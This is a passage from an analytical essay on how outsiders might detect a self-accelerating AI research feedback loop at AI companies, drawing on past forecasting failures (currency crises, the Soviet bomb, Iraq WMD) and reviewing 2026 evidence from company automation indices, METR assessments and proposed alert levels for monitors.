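*Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) tests how much warning of the 1997 Asian crisis three earlier models would have given someone using them in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third was somewhat informative but not reliable. According to *Safety from Currency Crashes* (2000), which cites these results, the signals approach gave a warning in 25% of the pre-crisis months, and 63% of its alarms were false. With a threshold that allowed fewer false alarms, it gave a warning in only 4% of those months. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, a later review, reports that at a strict threshold the approach caught 9% of crisis episodes, and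 44% of its alarms were still false.

Edison was a little more positive in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, a Federal Reserve paper. She found that an extended version of the system did fairly well at anticipating some of the crises of 1997 and 1998, but it had a high rate of false alarms and could not predict exactly when a crisis would come.

The fairest evidence comes from forecasts that economists made before they knew the outcome. Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had been tracking such forecasts from several models since 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one long-horizon model did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on a second long-horizon model was unclear, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly.

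These economists could set their thresholds using many past crises, and it was clear afterwards whether a crisis had happened. Analysts of AI companies have neither advantage, so a detection rate of 70% with 10% false alarms is probably optimistic for them. They would also need more precise timing. A currency signal counts as correct if a crisis comes any time in the next two years, but in Chan and colleagues' central case, AI progress becomes ten times faster within 18 months of full automation.

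### A missed alarm: the Soviet bomb

Governments have often had to judge secret programmes from outside, with far larger budgets than anyone monitoring AI companies is likely to have. From 1946, analysts in the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates tried to work out when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces their estimates through the records. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which went to the president in July 1948, they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and described mid-1950 as only "remotely possible". They repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

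They had evidence that pointed to an earlier date. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and no other use required that much. Shipping papers showed some of it going to a known uranium plant near Moscow, and wartime aerial photographs supported the source's production figures. The CIA calculated that the Soviet Union could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

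The analysts set this evidence aside because they believed the Soviet Union didn't have enough uranium ore for such a large programme. Their ore estimates came from pre-war geological surveys. But the Soviet Union was already mining ore in the Urals that was poor by American standards but good enough.

Their confidence in the geology limited what they could learn from the calcium shipments. Suppose they had allowed a 10% chance that the ore figures were badly wrong, and the shipments were 20 times as likely if the figures were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the shipments alone would have raised that chance to 69%.

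New intelligence in 1949 didn't correct the mistake. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, wrote in a memo accompanying the 1 July estimate that it was the first in which reliable intelligence backed up what had been educated guesses. The analysts now had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which is used in one type of reactor. With that type alone, the Soviet Union couldn't have made enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The other type needed very pure graphite. The analysts had not heard even a rumour that the Soviet Union was making or buying any, although they did not rule it out.

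The analysts kept mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet atomic bomb partly because of a plant that seemed designed to extract plutonium. Arneson pointed out that military planners used these estimates and preferred to be safe, so the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would solve its problems reasonably quickly. In October 1949, officials acknowledged in the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) that even this date was almost a year too late.

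Steury also faults the analysts for using the American project as a timetable for the Soviet one. The Soviet Union had help from published research, spies and German scientists, and it knew that a bomb would work. An outsider could make the same mistake by estimating a second AI company's progress from how long the first took, since AI companies also learn from one another.

An air-monitoring network that didn't depend on any forecast detected the test. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2019) reports that the network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, although analysts did not think a test was likely soon. On 9 September, Burr writes, the head of the CIA told President Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. An atomic test leaves a trace in the air that very little else can produce. Nobody has found a comparable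 trace of a software feedback loop, so monitors of AI companies have to work with signals more like the calcium.

### A false alarm: Iraq in 2002

Half a century later, US analysts made the opposite mistake. In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies, they concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and had probably stockpiled up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no sign that the nuclear programme had restarted, no biological weapons and no substantial chemical stockpile. The WMD Commission, which the president appointed to investigate the failure, called these assessments "all wrong" in its *Case Study* of Iraq.

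The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that the evidence did not support most of the main judgements as the agencies had stated them. It also criticised "layering", which means building a judgement on earlier judgements without carrying forward their uncertainty. For example, analysts took a particular type of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity, and from this judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgement became much of the basis for concluding that Iraq was producing chemical weapons again and had added to its stockpile in the past year.

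A chain of inferences can be weak even when each step seems reasonable. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are right is only 34%. For example, an analyst might notice that an AI company has limited customers' use of its models, infer that it has moved chips to research, infer from this that agents are using the chips, and conclude that the feedback loop has started. If she writes "probably" at every step, readers won't realise that the conclusion is unlikely.

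The WMD Commission found several other ways in which analysts had overestimated their evidence:

- Satellites took more than twice as many pictures of suspected weapons sites in 2002 as in 2001. The analysts didn't know how much the coverage had grown, so they took what may have been only an increase in pictures for an increase in activity.
- They often couldn't tell whether several reports came from several people or from one person several times. Almost all the information about mobile biological weapons facilities came from a single source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.
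- Confidence spread from one subject to another. One senior analyst had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little in the way of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports about biological weapons persuaded him otherwise.
- Two agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme for reasons that contradicted each other. The CIA relied on some aluminium tubes that it thought were for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy didn't think they were, but it found the other evidence sufficient.

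Outsiders who watch AI companies could easily mistake a wider search for an increase in automation, or count one source several times. If a monitoring group doubles the number of job pages and data centres it tracks, it will find more signs of automation even if automation hasn't increased. And ten news stories about a company's unreleased model may all come from one employee.

The analysts also treated missing evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding something. When United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active weapons programmes, many analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception and the inspectors' inexperience, so failed searches no longer counted as evidence against the theory that Iraq had them.

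Part of the reason was that the agencies had underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990, they judged that it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that it had been much closer to having one. The Senate committee thought this surprise had made analysts more willing to believe the worst, and that criticism of the agencies for failing to detect the 11 September 2001 plot had probably done the same.

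AI analysts could overcorrect in the same way. METR's team did not expect the speed-up it found at Anthropic, and people who were surprised by it may be too quick to see a feedback loop next time. An analyst who writes down her threshold and likelihood ratios in advance can still change them after a mistake, but she has to do so openly.

### When the company knows outsiders are watching

A company that knows which signals outsiders follow may change one of those signals or offer an innocent explanation for it. This lowers the detection rate without necessarily reducing false alarms at other companies. If the detection rate falls from 70% to 40%, an alarm is right only 17% of the time instead of 27%, and the chance that a company is self-accelerating despite raising no alarm doubles to about 3.4%. An analyst should be less reassured by the absence of an alarm but, given the Iraq case, should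 not treat it as evidence of concealment.

### Alert levels

Because an alarm will usually be wrong, the first response to it should require few resources and be easy to undo. After the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF started an exercise that works partly in this way. *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) explains that IMF staff look for unlikely but severe risks to the world economy, work out how to recognise each one as it emerges, and specify the policy changes it would require. They do this before anything has happened, when nobody has a position to defend.

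AI companies have barely begun to match signals to responses. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) reviewed the automation metrics that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, and found in October 2026 that neither company had proposed thresholds at which these metrics would trigger limits. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether Anthropic would do anything differently if the share of its research that AI leads rose from 26% to 50% or 90%.

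Outsiders could use their own simple scale, based on the combined probability that a company is self-accelerating. Its thresholds are judgements, and whoever has to respond should agree to them in advance.

| Level | Probability | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Below 10% | Review the company every quarter | Does not end |
| Watch | 10–25% | Review it every month and look for a signal that customer growth does not affect | After two reviews in a row below 10% |
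| Question | 25–50% | Ask the company in writing how much of its research compute runs agents and how fast its unreleased models are improving | When its answers, or other evidence, bring the probability below 25% |
| Check | Above 50% | Ask it to admit outside evaluators for a short visit, and not to extend internal use of its newest model until they finish | After four weeks, unless the evaluators find a reason to continue |

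Under the rule for acting on a probability, the Watch response is worthwhile if a miss would be at least nine times as bad as the extra reviews, which is easy to believe. The Check response is worthwhile if a miss would be at least as bad as a wrong alarm, but a wrong alarm at that level is much worse than one at Watch. Every level above Routine has a defined end because the agencies in 2002 had not agreed on any finding that would make them drop their theory.

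The alarm level depends on how carefully the analyst has combined her signals. In the worked example with six signals, multiplying all the ratios gave a probability of 26%, high enough to justify sending the company questions. Allowing for correlation between the signals lowered it to between 8% and 18%, which justifies only watching.

Dividing the response into stages also catches more real cases at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the analyst uses the loosest threshold in the earlier table, which detects 90% of real cases and has a false-alarm rate of 30%. She would follow up about six false alarms a year across five companies. If the follow-up questions confirm 80% of real cases and 5% of false ones, and their errors are independent of the signals' errors, the two stages together detect 72% of real cases with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. The outside signals alone would detect only about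 36% at that rate. The assumed accuracy of the follow-up questions is the weakest part of this estimate, because a company may refuse to answer or may describe its research in the most reassuring way.

Companies could also adopt graded responses themselves. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, those people would have to pause that work, and any release that depends on it, until they can. This first pause is small, but after repeated failures their unit would lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw the affected releases. The audits measure how well people understand the research, not how fast it is going, so a company could pass them all while its progress accelerated.

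In the interviews by Field and colleagues, one researcher worried that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less relevant it is to the danger of an intelligence explosion. A limit on AI's share of approved code, for instance, might have stopped a company that was still in the steady state. Tying the levels to a combined probability avoids relying on one metric, but it gives the company more room to dispute the number. That is less of a problem when the response is a letter than when it is a halt to research.

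A scale with several steps could also be too slow. In the central case, an analyst who learns five months late that the pace has doubled has only three months before it reaches ten times the original pace. She could not spend a quarter on each level, so she should be able to skip levels, and companies should agree to the questions and visits in advance.

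## An assessment from spring 2026, checked against later evidence

In spring 2026 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, tried to work out from public evidence whether the software feedback loop had already started. His essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looked at benchmarks, revenue, the productivity of AI companies' staff and the price of computing power, and ended with five things to watch over the next three months. He wrote it after 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and before METR published its test of the model in May.

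Several releases in quick succession had prompted the question. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months later.

### Four kinds of evidence

Todd began with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which by then combined 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so Mythos would be evidence of a further speedup only if it beat this faster trend. Epoch AI had not scored it yet, but outsiders estimated about 161, which was on trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months.

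Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version of the index contains more coding and more long tasks in which a model acts on its own, while Epoch AI's depends more on hard mathematics. He gave Anthropic's more weight because a feedback loop would probably start with coding. But the size of the jump in growth depends on which model is taken as its start. By Anthropic's estimates, growth on its index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the jump began with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. The second estimate rests almost entirely on Mythos.

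Todd's favourite single benchmark was METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR timed programmers it had hired, and one task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took them about eight hours. By Todd's figures, Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time and one-hour tasks 80% of the time. He had to infer the horizon for Mythos from its score on Anthropic's index, because horizons and index scores had moved together in the past. He got about 40 hours at 50% reliability, which is longer than any task in METR's set, and about six hours at 80%.

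All three readings come from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Outsiders rescaled Anthropic's scores to get the 161, and Todd used the same scores to infer the time horizons. An analyst who gave each reading its own likelihood ratio would have counted one set of test results three times.

Todd called revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. This acceleration could have happened without OpenAI or Anthropic growing any faster. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5 times a year, and another starts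 with 10 and grows 10 times a year, their total grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.4 times in the third.

Anthropic's revenue had tripled in the first quarter of 2026, equivalent to 81-fold growth over a year and faster than its trend. Todd thought this could not last, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many customers.

The evidence on productivity came from Anthropic's staff. In a survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. In February, staff gave a median estimate that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. The average estimate for Mythos was about four times. Anthropic later explained that this came from a March poll of 130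 employees, who compared their output with what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without any AI models. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

Todd expected the true gain to be much lower than reported, because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, and because the people who use AI most were the most likely to answer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, estimated the true gain at about 1.6 times. Since AI progress also needs computing power, Todd estimated that a gain of this size would speed up progress only about 1.2 times.

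Compute prices were the last of the four. As AI systems get better at valuable work, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips that run them. Todd estimated that an Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten workers as capable as GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote office worker while chips stayed scarce, the rental price might approach an office worker's wage of about $50 an hour. Prices had historically fallen about 30% a year, but in the previous four months they had risen 30%, leaving them nearly 50% above the old trend. Even at the new rate, a rise from $2 to $50 would take about four years.

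### His verdict

Todd gave four explanations for Mythos's lead on coding benchmarks:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was only catching up after falling behind on the index.
- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost customers about five times as much, which suggests a model about five times larger. That would bring forward gains that the company could not repeat at the same rate.
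- AI was learning general skills of planning and correcting its own errors, so the length of tasks it could do would grow faster and faster.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast, which would be the start of the feedback loop.

He found the first two most plausible. A reader of the essay disputed the third, pointing out that a junior developer who can handle a project lasting several weeks can't necessarily run one lasting years. Todd rejected the fourth because his estimated productivity gain of 1.2 times is too small to explain progress at three times the usual rate. Anthropic estimated that even if staff were four times as productive, progress would less than double.

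He concluded that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might be starting, but that it was too early to tell. He thought existing trends alone could lead to something like artificial general intelligence and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that an acceleration could shorten this to one or two.

He listed rival explanations, asked how large each effect could be, and committed to indicators before he knew the results. A formal method would require these steps, though he did not multiply probabilities. His weakness was that only one of the five indicators had a number attached.

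### The five indicators, half a year later

| What Todd said to watch | What happened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Mythos reaches about 6 hours on METR's tasks at 80% reliability | It reached 3 hours 6 minutes | No |
| Whether the next one or two big releases are above trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index | The leading models scored 162 to 166 by September | No, about on trend |
| Whether Anthropic's revenue keeps to its faster trend or slows to OpenAI's | Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier | It kept to the faster trend |
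| Whether better estimates of AI's effect on researchers appear | METR published an assessment from inside Anthropic in November | Yes |
| Whether compute prices keep rising | Demand kept growing faster than supply | Unclear |

The first answer is negative, but progress was still faster than the trend. Anthropic says that time horizons have been doubling about every four months, and that the trend at 80% reliability looks the same as at 50%. At that rate, going from Opus 4.6's one hour to 3 hours 6 minutes should have taken about six and a half months, but it took two. Reaching six hours would have taken more than ten months at the same rate, so Todd's threshold was probably stricter than he intended.

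Mythos beat the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Opus 4.6 had been on the 80% trend or slightly below it, which makes the next model's jump look larger. Estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon also differ, at 14 hours in Todd's essay and 12 in Anthropic's account. METR could say only that Mythos's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, because the model was at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. The benchmark that Todd considered most relevant to the feedback loop was therefore nearly unable to measure further progress.

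The index was clearer evidence, and it showed no sustained fourfold acceleration in public models. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. That is about 15 points a year, the rate Anthropic had estimated for the period before the jump. If growth had continued from Mythos's estimated 161 at 67.4 points a year, the best model in September would have scored close to 190, or about 173 at 28.8 points a year. The scales of the two indexes don't match exactly, and the 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone is seven points wide, but neither problem is large enough to hide a fourfold acceleration.

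The compute costs in Anthropic's October prospectus imply revenue of about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. This 14-fold growth is above Anthropic's usual tenfold, so growth had not slowed to OpenAI's rate. But half of this period was over before Todd wrote, and the growth mainly shows that customers wanted the product, which could have been true even if no Anthropic researcher had used it.

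Better estimates of productivity took longest. METR (2026) had already explained in February why comparing work done with and without AI was failing. Its first experiment, with data from early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer with AI tools. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The sample was therefore missing the people who gain most from AI, which probably makes the measured benefit too low. METR has since run a pilot without an AI-free group. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

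METR eventually answered Todd's question in its November assessment of Anthropic. Todd had asked for answers within three months, but this one took about seven.

Compute prices are the hardest to score, because the later evidence concerns the causes of high prices rather than the prices themselves. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was outrunning supply in May, which would push prices up, but that the capacity to run agents was also growing fast, which would push them down. Rising prices would have been weak evidence of the feedback loop anyway. Todd himself suggested that the first rise might be a blip caused by coding agents doing work for 30 cents that would take a person an hour and cost $30.

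An analyst who applied Todd's tests in September using only the public indicators would have found one jump in spring and no acceleration after it. METR then found that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Both findings can be true because the index follows the best public model from any company, whereas METR studied one company that may have been catching up and included models it had not released. Todd was right to withhold a verdict, but his estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up now looks low, at least for the autumn.

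### From productivity to pace

Part of the disagreement in spring was over how far productivity gains speed up AI progress. Todd thought that work done 1.6 times as fast would make AI progress 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that its pace would double only with a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times larger than the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its guess is that the pace would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and it says that the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give a figure of around eight.

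These positions can be compared using economists' fixed-share formula, in which pace equals labour productivity raised to a power between 0 and 1. A higher power means labour matters more relative to compute. Todd's numbers imply a power of 0.39, because 1.6^0.39 is 1.2.

| | Labour speed-up needed to double the pace | Implied power | Pace if staff are 1.6 times as productive | Pace if staff are 4 times as productive |
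|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | 40 times | 0.19 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 0.33 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Todd | 6 times | 0.39 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If productivity rose only 1.6 times, the choice of formula hardly matters. At four times it matters a great deal, and Anthropic's assumption gives by far the smallest effect. This assumption supported its system-card finding that there was no sustained twofold acceleration. (A system card is the report on a model's abilities and risks that a company publishes with it.)

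Outsiders can test the assumption against METR's later result. To make progress 1.9 times as fast, researchers would have to be 4 to 7 times as productive according to the last three lines of the table, and about 30 times as productive according to Anthropic's. Nobody has claimed a 30-fold gain. The numbers would be somewhat lower if AI caused most but not all of the speed-up, but Anthropic's assumption still looks wrong. The company seems to have moved away from it, since the private version of its August risk report gave a central estimate of just under two.

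The other three lines raise a different problem. If productivity gains in October really were 4- to 7-fold, either Greenblatt's spring estimate of 1.6 was too low or AI's contribution grew very quickly over the summer. The companies' own measures of automation support the second explanation but don't rule out the first.

### What the companies measured

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic went through internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a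 person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic's own models did the rating. A model that overrates AI's contribution would inflate every figure, and if newer models overrate it more than older ones do, part of the rise would come from the change in rater. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. Written records such as Slack messages also favour work that leaves a trace, so they can miss things like a researcher's decision, made on a walk, to drop a bad idea.

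Anthropic also had reason to prefer a high number. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that the company published the index days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and a dramatic figure supported his case. Still, a lenient judge would not easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, and OpenAI found a similar trend by a different method.

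The same release reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. This detail may matter more to outsiders than the 26%. To calculate the second share, Anthropic must have measured the total compute used for AI-driven research, which is the number outsiders most need to tell whether agents are taking chips from other uses.

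OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out eleven days earlier and measured the use of agents rather than their share of the work. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

It also broke down what the agents did. In January they mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August every kind of work had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. Researchers asked fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one support team had stopped holding office hours because so few people came. These observations are small but harder to inflate than survey answers, because they record changes in people's habits.

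Agents succeeded more often than in January, but they needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress would probably not increase as fast as these measures.

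### Independent checks

If AI were speeding up research in general, outsiders might see more discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in slope around January 2026 in public records from three fields. AI agents collected and analysed the data. The researchers audited the results but expected some mistakes to remain.

Reports of security vulnerabilities accelerated sharply. The number reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had discovered 18 of them. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the count rose from 9 to 36 by late June. Microsoft's count was running at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, although only 1.3% of its 2026 entries carried any AI label. The increase was smaller for the most serious vulnerabilities, and much smaller for those that attackers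 used. In the first half of 2026, one database of known vulnerabilities grew 45% over the previous six months, while its list of exploited ones grew 10%.

Mathematics probably accelerated too. New preprints in combinatorics nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. Mathematicians used AI to solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, for which they found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. But the extra preprints may not mean more results. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, checked preprints in June and found no rise in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper. Output per author had risen, mostly because papers had more co-authors.

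The third field, algorithm optimisation, is closest to AI research, and there METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. AI's five credited contributions accounted for a fairly small share of the roughly 700-fold gain since 2019. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster.

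Optimisation looks very different inside the companies. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Enthusiasts have worked on Stockfish and the speedruns for years, so the easy gains there are gone.

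METR suggests other reasons for the difference between the three fields. People may have spent more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, some fields may suit current models better, and AI companies may keep their own algorithms secret. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with building frontier language models, so outside competitors may have weaker help than the company's own staff. The flat series are therefore good evidence against a general surge in optimisation, but only moderate evidence against one inside the companies.

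*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a July 2026 study in which Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested the part of research that is hardest to score. They gave agents the questions behind two AI papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars of credit for AI models and computing, and freedom to choose their own approach. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

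The research team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and then never changed course. Their own AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent and hours remaining.

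Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The study's leaders are known sceptics about rapid self-improvement. They acknowledge this and recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Some of those collaborators thought the agents were stuck on early conclusions rather than uncreative. Better surrounding software might fix that without a better model.

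Anthropic had reported a success in April with a similar design. Its agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, Anthropic's staff chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, so the agents could check every attempt against a number. Kirgis and his colleagues' agents had to judge for themselves whether an idea was any good. Anthropic's result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

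Another Anthropic test supports the same conclusion. The company asked Claude to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. A second Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred Mythos's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

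### Which outside signals followed the companies' figures

Both companies' measures rose steeply between February and August. Anthropic's revenue, the number of reported vulnerabilities and the number of mathematics preprints rose over roughly the same period, and compute prices rose at least in spring. An outsider who combined these four signals would have concluded correctly that AI was doing much more work. But all four depend on what customers and the public do with AI, and they would have risen in the same way even if Anthropic had banned its own research teams from using Claude.

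The signals that measure the pace of progress showed no matching change. The Epoch Capabilities Index stayed on trend, the optimisation series were flat, and METR ran out of tasks long enough to measure the time horizon. Research's share of OpenAI's compute fell in 2025, though under the theory it should have risen. No public signal both moved with automation and was specific to AI companies. The closest was the spring jump in Mythos's coding scores, for which the main source was Anthropic's own index.

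### Why automation outran the pace

Agents have taken over the parts of research that are easiest to specify and check, so the bottleneck has moved to the rest. At Anthropic, reviewing all the code that Claude writes has become a bottleneck. The company also says that staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system sped up an important step in training Gemini by 23%, but that step took only about a twentieth of the total training time, so the total fell by 1%.

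Some of the new work is also worth less than the old. In April Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have done most of it without AI, so counting it as four years of research labour would overstate its effect on the next model. Code that passes a test can also need a lot of repair. METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests of a popular coding benchmark.

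Compute limits how much the extra labour can speed up research. OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 days for every human day, so if each agent-day were worth a quarter of a researcher's, research labour would have risen about 1.8 times. Todd's numbers imply that the pace of research scales with labour to the power of 0.39, so the pace would rise only 1.25 times. If an agent-day were worth as much as a human one, labour would be 4.1 times as large and the pace 1.7 times as fast. Even very heavy use of agents is therefore consistent with a pace well short of double, though the estimate depends heavily on what an agent-day is worth.

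OpenAI's own records show how scarce chips are. In August it restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure research environments, and the chips allocated to experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity that same week. Researchers evidently had a queue of experiments waiting for chips, so more agents proposing experiments would lengthen it.

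## Who can do the monitoring

METR gave the best answer to Todd's question, but it relied on access that Anthropic offered and that METR could not have demanded. Its assessment also covers only one company. Regular monitoring of several companies would need people who can see enough, report often and get answers from reluctant companies. Independent analysts, forecasters, governments, employees and evaluators placed inside the companies could each do part of this.

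### Independent analysts

Epoch AI publishes most of the public numbers that an outside assessment needs, including estimates of chips and data centres and a capabilities index. But it can't make companies answer questions, so its estimates of how they divide their compute rely on press reports and filings. Philanthropic grants have paid for much of its work, and OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. That is a conflict of interest when Epoch AI scores OpenAI's models, but it matters less for estimates based on satellite images and building permits.

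METR publishes its time horizons and reviews of companies' risk reports. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. METR might therefore go easy on a company that could withdraw this access. The November assessment is some evidence against this, since METR disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted.

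Access doesn't guarantee a precise answer. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders who send questions to a company can learn even less. For METR's May risk report, Google stated that its staff use AI in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task" (quoted in Chan and colleagues), which an analyst can't turn into a number.

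The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that also relies on donations, publishes forecasts and scenarios. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025), describes a rapid software feedback loop, so its members' reputations would benefit if one started. So far they don't seem to have exaggerated the pace, since thezvi calculates that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

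These groups use one another's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They are also small. At eleven weeks per company, one METR team would need more than a year to assess five companies once, and its findings about the first would be about ten months old by the time it finished the last.

### Forecasters

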